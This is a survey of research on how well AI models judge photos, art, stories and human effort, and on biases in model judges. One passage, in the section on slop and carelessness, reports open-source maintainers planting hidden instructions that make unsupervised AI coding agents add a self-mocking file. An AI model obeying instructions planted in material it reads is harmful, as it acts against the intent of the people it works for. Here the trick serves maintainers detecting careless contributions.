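The raters agreed much more about similarity. Their average ratings for 150 pairs of model and human critiques ranged from 1.81 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 2.59 (the human annotators), on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means "mostly different" and 3 means "half similar". The model judges therefore recognised that the critiques made different points, but disagreed about which points were worth making. Low similarity alone doesn't show that models critique photos differently from people, because people's critiques also differ from one another. On a measure of shared wording, human critiques of the same photo scored .147 when compared with one another, and the models' critiques scored .128 to .147 when compared with the human ones.

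A clearer difference is that models cover nearly everything, while people choose what to mention. Ghiasvand and colleagues used keywords to check which of seven aspects each critique discussed. The last row of the table shows the average number of aspects per critique, which is the sum of the percentages.

| Aspect | People | GPT-5.5, 50–150 words | Gemma-4-31B, 30–60 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 48% | 99% | 94% |
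| Lighting | 23% | 78% | 57% |
| Colour | 22% | 69% | 36% |
| Exposure | 11% | 36% | 28% |
| Technique | 34% | 63% | 51% |
| Mood | 11% | 64% | 41% |
| Subject | 36% | 82% | 49% |
| Aspects per critique | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

With the shorter limit, Gemma wrote slightly fewer words than people did but covered twice as many aspects. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the keyword search missed more aspects in the human critiques, which use fewer technical terms.

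Choosing what to mention is part of judging a picture. If a photo has a crooked horizon, dull light and a distracting background, a critic who mentions only the horizon is telling the photographer what to fix first. Giving all three equal space leaves the photographer to decide. But people on the forum may be selective partly for reasons other than good judgement, since volunteers write quickly and have little reason to repeat earlier comments. The models also became somewhat more selective when the prompt asked for three critiques at once.

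Another test in the same study showed that a critique can depend very little on the photo. The researchers gave the models the title and text of 500 posts without the image. They then scored how close in topic the models' critiques were to the human ones, using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In the main version of the test, critiques written without the photo scored .54 to .61, compared with .60 to .65 for those written with it. The strongest models gained the most from seeing the photo (.07 for GPT-5.5 and .09 for Kimi-K2.6), so they were at least using it more. But a model could score well by giving sensible general advice about a photo it had never seen.

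### How a correct total can rest on wrong parts

Overall ratings can hide similar problems. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson studied this in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), using generated images and general models from 2024. More than forty AI researchers compared pairs of images and chose the better one overall and on each of six attributes: aesthetics, style, anatomy, freedom from visual glitches, whether the requested objects were present, and whether they were in the right places. The models then rated the same pairs.

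The paper concludes that the models' overall ratings align well with people's, which seems generous. GPT-4o did best among the general models, with a correlation of .46 and a kappa of .18. PickScore, the small reward model, reached a correlation of .50. When college students rated some of the pairs, their ratings correlated with the AI researchers' at .75 to .88, depending on the question, so people agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them.

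The models also weighed the attributes differently from people. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, the only one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings followed closely. Models also agreed best with people on that attribute, so Claude may have relied on what it could judge most easily. GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes correlated very weakly with one another, although people's were often related. With short stories, by contrast, the model judges gave nearly the same ratings for every quality. Some of the difference could be noise, since erratic ratings can't correlate strongly with anything.

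Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested four attributes separately. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 images of human bodies, half of them with joints in impossible positions. On a sample of these, a human evaluator was right 78% of the time, while the five general models scored between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. The models often rejected possible poses, such as a person kicking a football. When identifying whether an image was in a named style, they were right 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 79% for the human evaluator. They were better at checking whether one object was above, below or beside another, but the best model scored 75%, compared with 99% for the human evaluator.

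The evidence that models fail on aesthetics is weaker, because the "correct" scores came from another model, AesExpert. A low correlation shows disagreement with AesExpert, which isn't necessarily bad taste. GPT-4o's scores correlated with AesExpert's at .58, not far below the human evaluator's .67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached .26 and Gemini 1.5 Flash .04.

A simple calculation shows how a judge can miss something so important and still give plausible totals. Suppose people give equal weight to anatomy and polish, while a model looks only at polish. If the two qualities vary equally and correlate at r across the images, the model's scores will correlate with people's at

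√((1 + r)/2).

If polish and anatomy correlate at r = .6 across a set of images, a model that ignores anatomy still reaches an overall correlation of .89. If the two qualities are unrelated, it reaches .71. If a new image generator produces very polished pictures with worse anatomy, and r falls to -.6, the same model reaches only .45. A high overall correlation on one set of images may therefore not last when the images change.

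Models also differ from people in how they relate emotion to beauty. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), people's ratings of an image's beauty had no significant relation to their ratings of how much craving it aroused. The relation was strongly negative in GPT's ratings and strongly positive in Claude's and Gemini's.

### Drawings and paintings

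Drawings make it easier to see what a model might be relying on, because they contain so little. Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, asked six recent general models to rate the creativity of 1,500 sketches, which people had made by adding to an incomplete shape. The models also rated 992 images that DALL-E 3 had generated from people's words. On the generated images, all six models' ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (.57 to .68). On the sketches, the correlation was again .68 for Gemini 3 Flash but only .29 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

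Much of the agreement on sketches could come from the amount of drawing on the page. Orwig and Beaty measured this as the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply, as it does at the edge of a line. This measure alone correlated at .64 with the human ratings, a higher correlation than five of the six models achieved. After the researchers controlled for it, the models' correlations ranged from .17 for GPT-5.4 Mini to .56 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's ratings therefore evidently reflected something people value besides the amount of drawing, which was true of GPT-5.4 Mini's ratings only to a small degree.

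Recognising what a sketch showed also made little difference to how closely the models' ratings matched people's. In a second experiment, three of the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and they misidentified the subject about a third of the time. Their ratings correlated with people's at .43 for those sketches and .49 for the ones they identified correctly. Writing out the reasoning didn't make the scores more accurate, and one model's correlation fell by about .07.

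The models also rated sketches lower than people did, and generated images higher. People gave the sketches an average of 2.95 out of 5, while the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19, despite a prompt to judge the idea rather than the artistic quality. For the generated images, the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63, compared with 2.39 for people. A model that ranks pictures well within each type could therefore still be unfair to the sketches in a contest that included both.

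In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), human raters scored artists' drawings well above those by non-artists and by an image generator. GPT-4o's scores were similar to the human scores on average but didn't distinguish between the groups, so the similar averages don't show that it could tell good drawings from bad ones.

Trained judges do much better on paintings when they have learned from paintings. *Bridging Cognitive Gap* (2025) describes ArtQuant, a judge trained on a collection of paintings and drawings with experts' scores. Its rank correlation with the human scores was .871, slightly above the human baseline of .837. A model that learns from many scores can predict the typical one without sharing any individual's quirks, so the higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that ArtQuant has better judgement than an expert.

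General models in the same test overrated weak paintings but came closer to human scores on strong ones. The paper suggests exceptional merit may be easier to recognise, but a judge that praised everything would produce the same pattern. Cao and colleagues also found that general models tend to praise images whatever their quality.

Chinese painting is a harder test for models that learned mostly from photographs and Western art, because it doesn't depend on realism or linear perspective. In *HanMoVLM*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade 600 Chinese paintings, some real and some generated, from 0 to 5. GPT-5.1 gave the correct grade 17.7% of the time, about the same as random guessing among six grades. Gemini 3 Pro got 33.8%, and a judge the researchers trained for the task got 46.7%.

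These results depend on some questionable grades. For the real paintings, the researchers used auction valuations, which also reflect the artist's fame and the rarity of the work. For the generated paintings, they used grades that Gemini 3 Pro gave and experts then reviewed, so the test partly compares Gemini with itself.

Yang and colleagues' other test is more convincing, because 43 researchers with backgrounds in Chinese painting ranked the works themselves. The trained judge's rankings had a rank correlation of .85 with theirs, compared with .21 for GPT-5.1, .07 for PickScore and -.28 for a general aesthetic scorer. The reported percentages fit a test with only 22 sets of four images, so small differences between the weaker judges mean little. The trained judge's lead is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. However, all the images came from image generators, and the judge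 may not do as well on paintings by people.

General models have also done poorly at judging brush calligraphy. *Local Brushstroke Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Feedback* (2026) compared model and expert scores for the brushstrokes in 45 works and found no significant overall rank correlation for any of the general models. In a sample that size, a Kendall's tau of about .2 would normally be significant, so the test could have missed weak agreement but probably not strong agreement. The models did worst on hooked strokes, where a judge has to infer the brush's movement from the mark it left.

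Models show a similar gap between seeing and interpreting when they write about art. In Yu, Wen and colleagues' *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), fifteen models were better at describing artworks from six traditions than at explaining their cultural meaning. Their critiques of Western art also scored higher than those of other art, though the scores came from a model that may have had the same bias. *CArtBench* (2026) compared models' appreciations of Chinese artworks with ones written by experts. The best model scored .261 on the benchmark's main automatic measure, against .698 for human writers.

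Results from photographs and generated images are thus a poor guide to how well a model will judge art. When ArtiMuse was trained only on AVA's photographs, its correlation fell from .827 to .395 on the mixed collection, where nearly a third of the images are paintings, drawings or calligraphy. The unfamiliar art can't explain the whole fall, because the raters also changed from non-experts to experts, and the correlation dropped to between .65 and .70 even on other photographs.

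A better test would have current general models score a large set of human-made paintings that several experts had rated. *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) uses two suitable collections, although their scores measure different things. LAPIS has 11,723 art images chosen with the help of art historians. BAID has 60,337 artworks, but its scores come from preference votes, so they measure popularity rather than expert opinion.

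## Can models tell how much human effort went into a work?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models can tell how much human effort went into a work, though the literature is large and growing fast, so such a test may exist. Researchers have asked models to rate the quality, creativity and beauty of works, but apparently haven't asked them to estimate the hours or care behind a work and checked the estimates against a record of how it was made. The nearest evidence concerns how people judge effort, and how well people and models recognise machine work. It suggests that effort is hard to judge from the finished work alone, and that generative AI has made it harder.

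### Hours, skill, care and authorship

"A lot of work went into this" can mean that the work took many hours, that its maker was skilled, that the maker chose carefully, or that a person made it rather than a machine. These often but don't always go together. A master calligrapher can write a superb character in ten seconds. A photographer who takes 400 pictures in an afternoon and then spends a week deciding which one to keep has put most of the effort into choosing. Someone who quickly writes a birthday limerick is its author, even though it took little work.

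A person can put time and care into an image that a machine generates. Marmorstein (2025), in *AI art doesn't lack 'soul', it lacks signal*, describes artists who spend hours revising prompts, rejecting images and stitching the good ones together until the result matches what they had in mind. Royalty (2026), in *Legibility of Effort*, similarly argues that language models have made much of the work in software easier, but a good program still requires many hard decisions.

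A judge would need evidence from outside the work to check any of this. A clock or a log would give the hours, and drafts and rejected versions would show the care. Skill is easier to see across several works than in one, since a single success may be luck. Without such evidence, the judge has to infer the process from the result, and many different processes can lead to the same result. For example, *Painting Many Pasts*, a 2020 study, trained a model to turn a finished painting into a time-lapse video of how an artist might have painted it. Because artists work in such different ways, the model was designed to produce a range of plausible processes instead of a single one. The problem is even harder with a poem, because a line that took a week of revision can be identical to one that came at once.

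### The effort heuristic

Kruger and colleagues (2004) tested the effort heuristic in three experiments by giving people different accounts of the labour behind the same work.

In the first experiment, participants rated a poem more favourably, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. In the second, participants compared two paintings by Deborah Kleven. Half were told that the first painting took 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. Participants tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In the third experiment, people rated a piece of medieval armour higher when they believed the smith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15. This effect was larger when the picture of the armour was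 blurry than when it was sharp, so people seem to rely on effort more when they can't see an object well enough to judge it.

The painting result has held up better than the poem result. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the first two experiments, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. That attempt supported the painting result, but the poem result did not replicate with one group of online participants and was mixed with another.

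People don't always rate a work more highly when they think it took more effort. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, undergraduates gave everyday drawings lower creativity ratings when they believed the drawings had taken more effort. Perhaps they saw hours of work on a simple sketch as a sign of little talent. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that people's inferences from effort change easily, depending on whether they have in mind that good art takes effort or talent.

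Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, studied readers' guesses about the effort behind machine-written fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each of 254 readers saw one of them. The author line named a human writer or Claude, or was missing. Readers rated the story and guessed how long the author had spent writing and refining it. For stories with a human name, the median guess was two hours but the average was nearly nineteen, because a few people gave huge figures. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which is much less affected by extreme answers.

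| Author line | Typical guess (geometric mean) | Overall rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 148 minutes | 4.72 |
| None | 75 minutes | 4.37 |
| Claude | 6 minutes | 4.52 |

The author line had a very large effect on readers' guesses about writing time, but the differences in ratings were small enough to be chance. Still, readers who guessed longer times enjoyed the stories more (a correlation of .29 overall, and .37 among readers who saw Claude's name). The effort heuristic could explain this, but readers who enjoyed a story may instead have assumed that someone worked hard on it. Todasco and Cesare varied the author line but not the stated hours, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

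Other experiments have found similar effects with pictures. *Humans versus AI* (2023) reports that people gave artworks higher ratings for effort and time when the works were labelled as human-made. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), 119 people rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels, and rated those labelled as AI-made about half a standard deviation lower for skill. People thus seem to base much of their judgment of effort and skill on the label. According to *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026), viewers use whatever cues they have because they rarely see how a piece was made.

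Without a label, a model can judge effort only from visible signs of labour. For the sketches that Orwig and Beaty collected, a sign as crude as the amount of drawing on the page predicted people's creativity ratings better than most of the models did. People may have rated fuller sketches higher because of the effort heuristic, but those sketches may also just contain more developed ideas.

### Why fine detail is weaker evidence than it was

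Marmorstein explains that viewers could once take beauty in art as evidence of effort, and effort as evidence of conviction. A beautiful painting took days or weeks, after years of training, and few people would spend so long on something unless they thought it was worth expressing. With image generators, beauty is no longer evidence of effort, because someone with no particular idea can get a beautiful picture in seconds.

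Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after we have seen its effect, shows how much evidence is lost. For a work with fine detail,

P(labour | detail) = P(detail | labour) × P(labour) / [P(detail | labour) × P(labour) + P(detail | quick) × P(quick)].

The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that half of all works take a lot of labour, that 80% of those show fine detail, and that 10% of quick works do. Then

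P(labour | detail) = (.8 × .5) / (.8 × .5 + .1 × .5) = .89.

Now suppose that generators raise the share of quick works with fine detail to 70%. The same calculation gives

P(labour | detail) = (.8 × .5) / (.8 × .5 + .7 × .5) = .53,

which is barely more than the 50% we started with.

Plainness also becomes weaker evidence of haste. A work without fine detail has an 18% chance of being laborious under the first set of figures and a 40% chance under the second, so a judge who treats plainness as a sign of haste will be wrong much more often.

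The calculation makes the judge's task look easier than it is, because generators also make quick works far more numerous. If there are four quick works for every laborious one, a finely detailed work has only a .22 probability of being laborious. Examining the same detail more closely won't help, so the judge needs either other clues that quick works still lack or many weak ones. Before generators, fine detail was 8 times as common in laborious works as in quick ones, and afterwards it is only 8/7 times as common. Matching the old clue would take sixteen independent clues of the new strength, and clues within a single picture are rarely independent.

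Experimental economists have run into the same problem, because they study effort by paying people to do tedious tasks and assuming that a correct answer took work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models. The models averaged between 90% and 100% on four of them, including adding three numbers and decoding a string of letters, but only 25% on small sudokus and 27% on counting the zeros in a table. Someone who chose the best model for each task would still get 93% of the answers right, and every model cost much less than the answers would earn at typical rates.

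Counting zeros takes a person less thought than sudoku, but it was nearly as hard for the models. The features of a work that still indicate human labour may therefore not be the ones that look most laborious to people. Those features will also stop indicating it as models improve, since the best model already counted the zeros correctly in 85% of attempts.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use works whose creation was recorded, such as stories with keystroke logs or paintings filmed from start to finish. A model would see only the finished work and estimate how many hours it took. A range would be more informative than a single figure, because the exact time can't be determined from the work alone. Researchers could then check whether the true hours fell inside the model's 90% ranges about 90% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language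 Models* (2026) uses ranges to date art, predicting from an image both an artwork's year and an interval of plausible years.

Length would be the main confounder. A novel takes longer to write than a limerick, so a model's estimates could correlate highly with effort if it only counted words. A fair test compares works of similar length, ideally by the same person, since some people work faster than others.

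*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) comes close to this design, although it studies job applications and doesn't ask a model to estimate anyone's hours. It compares workers' written proposals with the effort they spent reading the job post and writing a response. Before language models were available, proposals that took more effort sent a stronger signal to employers, with diminishing returns. This also held when the researchers compared proposals by the same worker, so it wasn't just that diligent people write better. A finished proposal from that period therefore carried some information about the time spent on it.

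People did badly on a similar task in Todasco and Cesare's experiment. Readers who saw no author line typically guessed that stories a model can produce in seconds had taken 75 minutes to write. That guess might have been sensible for a human writer, and the readers had no particular reason to suspect a machine. Estimating the time is difficult because the estimate depends on an assumption about whether a person or a machine did the writing.

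### Telling human work from machine work

Recognising machine authorship is a different task from measuring effort, but it is much easier to test because the experimenter knows who made each work. In the largest picture test, Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, about 11,000 people sorted fifty pictures into human and AI work. The test dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current image generators. The human pictures ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital art. Scott Alexander, who ran the test, removed AI images with obvious faults such as misshapen hands, and avoided the glossy style typical of the image generator DALL-E.

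The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Many people judged the pictures by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If each style had been half human and half AI, participants would have called 75% of the 19th-century-style pictures human, but only 31% of the digital ones. About 60% thought a painting by Ingres was AI-generated. It shows a temple with Greek lettering, which looks like gibberish to someone reading it as English.

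Professional artists did somewhat better, at 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right, which is far too good to be luck. Some of them may have recognised famous paintings, since the test included works by Gauguin and Basquiat.

One digital artist who did very well on an early version said she looked for logic in the details. She said a good human picture has it, and an artist who doesn't know what a detail should be leaves it vague. In one of the AI pictures, a ruined gateway, she found ornaments that didn't depict anything and a pattern that started and then broke off. If she is right, coherent detail may still be useful evidence even when the mere presence of detail no longer is. But this was one person's account of one picture, and newer generators may make fewer of these mistakes.

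Readers did better with the five-sentence stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected. Even non-experts could usually tell whether a person or a machine had written them. But Alexander chose his pictures to be hard and the researchers didn't choose stories that way, so the results don't show that human and machine work is easier to tell apart in prose than in pictures.

None of these scores measures effort. A *trained detector*, a program that learns from labelled examples of human and machine work, could sort all fifty pictures correctly without measuring how long any of them took. Some of the AI pictures may have taken a hobbyist an evening of rejected attempts, but the test didn't record that. Authorship is also not a guide to what people like. The two most popular pictures in the test were by AI, and they were also the two favourites among the 1,278 people who said they loathed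 AI art.

### Slop and the signs of carelessness

Calling a text "slop" is closer to judging the care behind it than to identifying its author. People use the word for generic, low-quality content that seems to come from AI. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had expert writers mark the offending passages in 150 news articles and 100 question-answering texts. Readers considered some human-written text slop but not all of the model-written text.

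The researchers then tested whether models could find the slop. Even capable reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could not do so reliably. Standard automatic measures also did not match the writers' judgments of relevance, coherence and fluency, although features of sentence structure helped somewhat. Models released since then may do better. The models' failure would make sense if model judges tend to rate machine prose highly, as the ratings of the five-sentence stories suggest. A judge that favors such prose is unlikely to mark it as a fault, and might just as easily give ornate nonsense a high rating.

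Even a model that matched the expert writers perfectly would be predicting their impressions, not the effort that went into the work. Someone can work for days on an article that turns out generic. To test whether slop indicates carelessness, researchers would need to know how the writers and the people prompting the models worked.

In practice, people rely on rules of thumb to judge effort. Royalty and his friends keep a list of signs that someone used a language model to build a website, such as a warm cream background with one accented word in a different font. When he sees the default style of Claude's websites, he assumes the author gave no thought to the design, and often not much to the rest of the site. He admits this is unfair, and anyone who knows the signs can easily avoid them by asking the model for a different style.

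Some maintainers of open-source software have a better test for carelessness than how polished the code looks. They plant hidden instructions that lead a badly supervised AI agent to add a file in which it calls itself a "sad, dumb little AI driver". A contributor who checks the work will notice the file and remove it, so leaving it in shows carelessness. Other maintainers have stopped trying to tell careful contributions from careless ones. According to Royalty, the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders in January 2026.

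### Should effort count?

The simplest argument for counting effort is that it usually improves the work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) argues this on the grounds that paintings and books generally benefit from longer attention. But if effort matters only because it improves the work, a judge who can assess the work properly doesn't need to know about the effort. The same review points out that inspiration sometimes produces something excellent very quickly, and it would be odd to mark an excellent poem down because it took little time.

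A stronger argument is that effort can be part of what we admire. Royalty once built a version of the game Flappy Bird that ran inside Finder, the file browser on Apple computers. It was useless, but people loved it, and he thinks this was partly because someone had put real time into something so pointless. If a model had written the same program in a minute, the game would play identically, but there would be less to admire. Similarly, people still admire champion weightlifters even though a forklift can lift more.

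Psychological research suggests that this attitude is common. Celniker (2022) cites several lines of work suggesting that people may value a hard worker above an equally productive one who works less. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) describe research in which people preferred originals to duplicates, including in art. This preference shows that people care where a work came from as well as how it looks, but it isn't about hours, since a copyist may work as long as the original artist.

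This evidence shows that people value effort, but they could be wrong to do so. Someone who prefers a painting after hearing that it took 26 hours has learned nothing new about how it looks. Marmorstein, who cares deeply about what lies behind a work, still holds that effort signals meaning but doesn't create it. Artists have always been able to produce technically excellent work without meaning.

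Suppose two people enter the same poem, word for word, in a contest. One spent eighteen hours writing it, and the other got it from a model in ten seconds. Both entries must get the same mark for how good the poem is to read, because the text is identical. The eighteen hours clearly matter to how much credit each entrant deserves, but no judge, human or machine, can tell from the text who spent them. A contest that wants to reward labour should therefore ask entrants for drafts or a recording of the work instead of relying on a model's guess.

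## Does a model's verdict depend on who made the work?

Model judges often score machine writing above human writing when they don't know who wrote it, which is a *preference for machine text*. When the works carry author labels, judges tend to favour those labelled as human, even if a machine wrote them. This is *attribution bias*, a change in the verdict caused by the label alone. The two effects are opposed, so a judge could rank a machine-written story first when authorship is hidden and score it lower when it is labelled as machine-written.

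### Two hundred unlabelled stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi collected 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction from one another's prompts, and 20 from each of five late-2025 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and a model judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them.

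The 115 readers ranged from professors to people with no academic background. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from December 2024 that had written none of the stories. It rated one quality at a time, because in early trials its scores for different qualities were too alike when it gave them all at once. The average ratings were:

| Quality | People, human stories | People, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
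|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
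| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The judge mostly exaggerated the readers' slight preference for the model stories. The readers gave these stories slightly higher averages on every quality except surprise, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge scored them significantly higher on all eleven qualities and gave every model story a perfect 5 on six of those qualities.

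The perfect scores are evidence of leniency as well as preference. On creativity, the judge's gap between the two groups (.10) was no wider than the readers' (.11), because the human stories had almost perfect scores too. The prompt may have contributed to this leniency. Under its instructions, a 5 meant clear and strong evidence of a quality, whereas for the readers it meant "excellent", and a competent story can easily show clear evidence of elaboration without being excellent. The preference is easier to see on novelty, where the human stories scored further from the maximum and the judge's gap was .70, compared with .15 for the readers.

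The readers' near-tie is uncertain, partly because they gave only 441 evaluations, or about two per story. Judging by the standard errors, their true preference on creativity could lie anywhere from .14 points in favour of the human stories to .36 in favour of the model ones. Translation could also have hidden differences in style that the readers would otherwise have noticed. About 91% of them were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was reading a model's wording.

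Among the human stories alone, the judge agreed best with people on elaboration, with a Kendall's tau of .31, compared with .23 on creativity. These figures are low, but with so few readers even a perfect judge couldn't have scored very high. If a single reader's reliability was between .10 and .33, the values implied earlier for students and poets rating poems, the average of 2.2 readers' ratings would have a reliability of .20 to .52. A perfect judge would then correlate with that average at .44 to .72, which corresponds to a tau of roughly .29 to .51. The judge's agreement on elaboration may therefore be close to the best possible, but its near-zero agreement on surprise is poor even allowing for the small number of readers.

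The study used one judge and one source of stories, and the models wrote from different prompts than the people did. On its own, the study can't show that stronger judges share the preference or that the preference extends to published fiction. But Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 had shown the same preference with the five-sentence stories, and it also appears well outside fiction.

### Do models favour their own writing?

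Tutone and colleagues call Llama's behaviour as a judge a self-preference bias, but Llama had written none of the stories. It must have been responding to something that the five other models' writing had in common. If each judge favoured only its own writing, a contest organiser could cancel much of the bias by using judges from several developers, but that won't work if the judges have the same preferences.

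Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models from 2024 or earlier had each described the same products, research papers and films that people had described. The same five models then chose between a human description and a machine one, seeing each pair in both orders. If y_ij is the share of choices in which judge j picked the text by model i over the human text, then

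y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + error.

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the appeal of model i's writing across all judges, and b_j is judge j's general tendency to favor machine text. γ applies only when a model judges its own writing. Because every model judged every other, γ is the average share for a model's own texts minus the average share for other models' texts. For products, it was .788 − .775 = .013.

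Across the three kinds of text, γ was .019, small enough to be chance. The experiment could have missed an effect below about .04 but would probably have detected a larger one. The models' shared preference was much stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people did so in 36%. Żatuchin acknowledges that the answer bears on his business, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. But the data are public, and he reproduced the original figures from them.

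Some newer models seem to favour their own family's writing. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had three 2026 models write 90 academic texts, essays and reports and score one another's work out of 10. With no author named, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts .55 points higher than expected from its general leniency and the quality of the writing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own .34 higher than expected, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own .28 lower. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent judges without labels and found no self-preference in the average score, after controlling for other explanations and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between texts.

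The evidence closest to literature also suggests a small effect. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model judges compared pieces of feedback on stories. A Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured feedback from smaller models in their own families by only 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more than the other judges did. Using judges from several developers would therefore remove some bias, but most of the preference for machine text would remain.

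### Why would a judge prefer machine prose?

One explanation is that language models tend to write in probable words, and a model judge may give higher scores to text that it finds predictable. Żatuchin cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges favoured predictable (low-perplexity) text regardless of who wrote it. In the story experiment, the judge's scores for all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose. The relation was strongest for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to rate stories with more predictable wording as more original.

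That correlation could simply reflect the judge's preference for the model stories, which may also have been more predictable. But Tutone and colleagues report a similar negative correlation among the human stories alone, where authorship can't explain it. The readers' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, with a correlation of -.23 for effectiveness, so a judge that gives unpredictable wording lower scores isn't necessarily biased.

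*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) offers indirect support from summaries of documents. Judges preferred machine summaries, even those written by smaller models, to human ones, and the preference was stronger when the two summaries had less wording in common. The paper suggests that models with different training may share some trait of style. It doesn't identify the trait, which could be predictable wording or something else.

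Polish is a second explanation, and it overlaps with familiarity because polished prose tends to be predictable. Amateur writers make mistakes that current models rarely make, and the judge gave the human stories only 4.43 for fluency. The judge also seems to have scored creativity largely by detail. Its creativity scores correlated most closely with its elaboration scores, while the readers' creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise.

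An experiment that changes the style but keeps the content would be better evidence. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Surface*. When they rewrote competing answers in a single style, the judges' preference for their own answers fell by a third to a half. Style therefore accounted for much of that preference, but the experiment tested only how judges treat their own writing, and it used general questions and translations. A similar experiment with stories would be harder, because rewriting a story's prose changes part of what readers value in it.

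Length probably matters less here than in chat answers. The researchers limited the model stories to 200 to 500 words but kept the human stories at their original lengths. A preference for longer text could explain the result only if the human stories were mostly shorter, but the analysis didn't control for length.

The machine texts may also be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because of its higher quality, which makes bias hard to isolate. Researchers can check which maths answer is right, but they have to rely on people to judge stories, and the result depends on which people they ask. The judge's preference seems exaggerated compared with that of the mostly Italian readers, but backwards compared with that of the two experts who read the five-sentence stories.

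### Ninety-nine ways to tell a story

To measure the effect of a label, researchers need to change the label and keep the text the same. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles.

The researchers chose thirty of the exercises, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. They gave it only Queneau's plain opening version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite the story in a Cockney dialect. Each judge chose whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched the named style.

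The judges were 556 people, who each saw five pairs of passages, and 13 models. Seven of the models dated from before 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and six from the first half of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4. The pairs had no labels, true labels or swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's passage to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. In a follow-up, the 13 models and GPT-4 each wrote all thirty exercises, and each judged the versions written by all fourteen models. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine passage.

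| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models judging 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The labels shifted the models' judgments about two and a half times as much as people's. All thirteen models shifted in the same direction. The standardised shift ranged from .40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with .28 for people. The last column combines two effects, because swapping the labels attributes the machine passage to a human and Queneau's passage to a machine. Among the models, the machine passage lost 19.6 points with true labels and gained 14.7 with false ones, compared with no labels.

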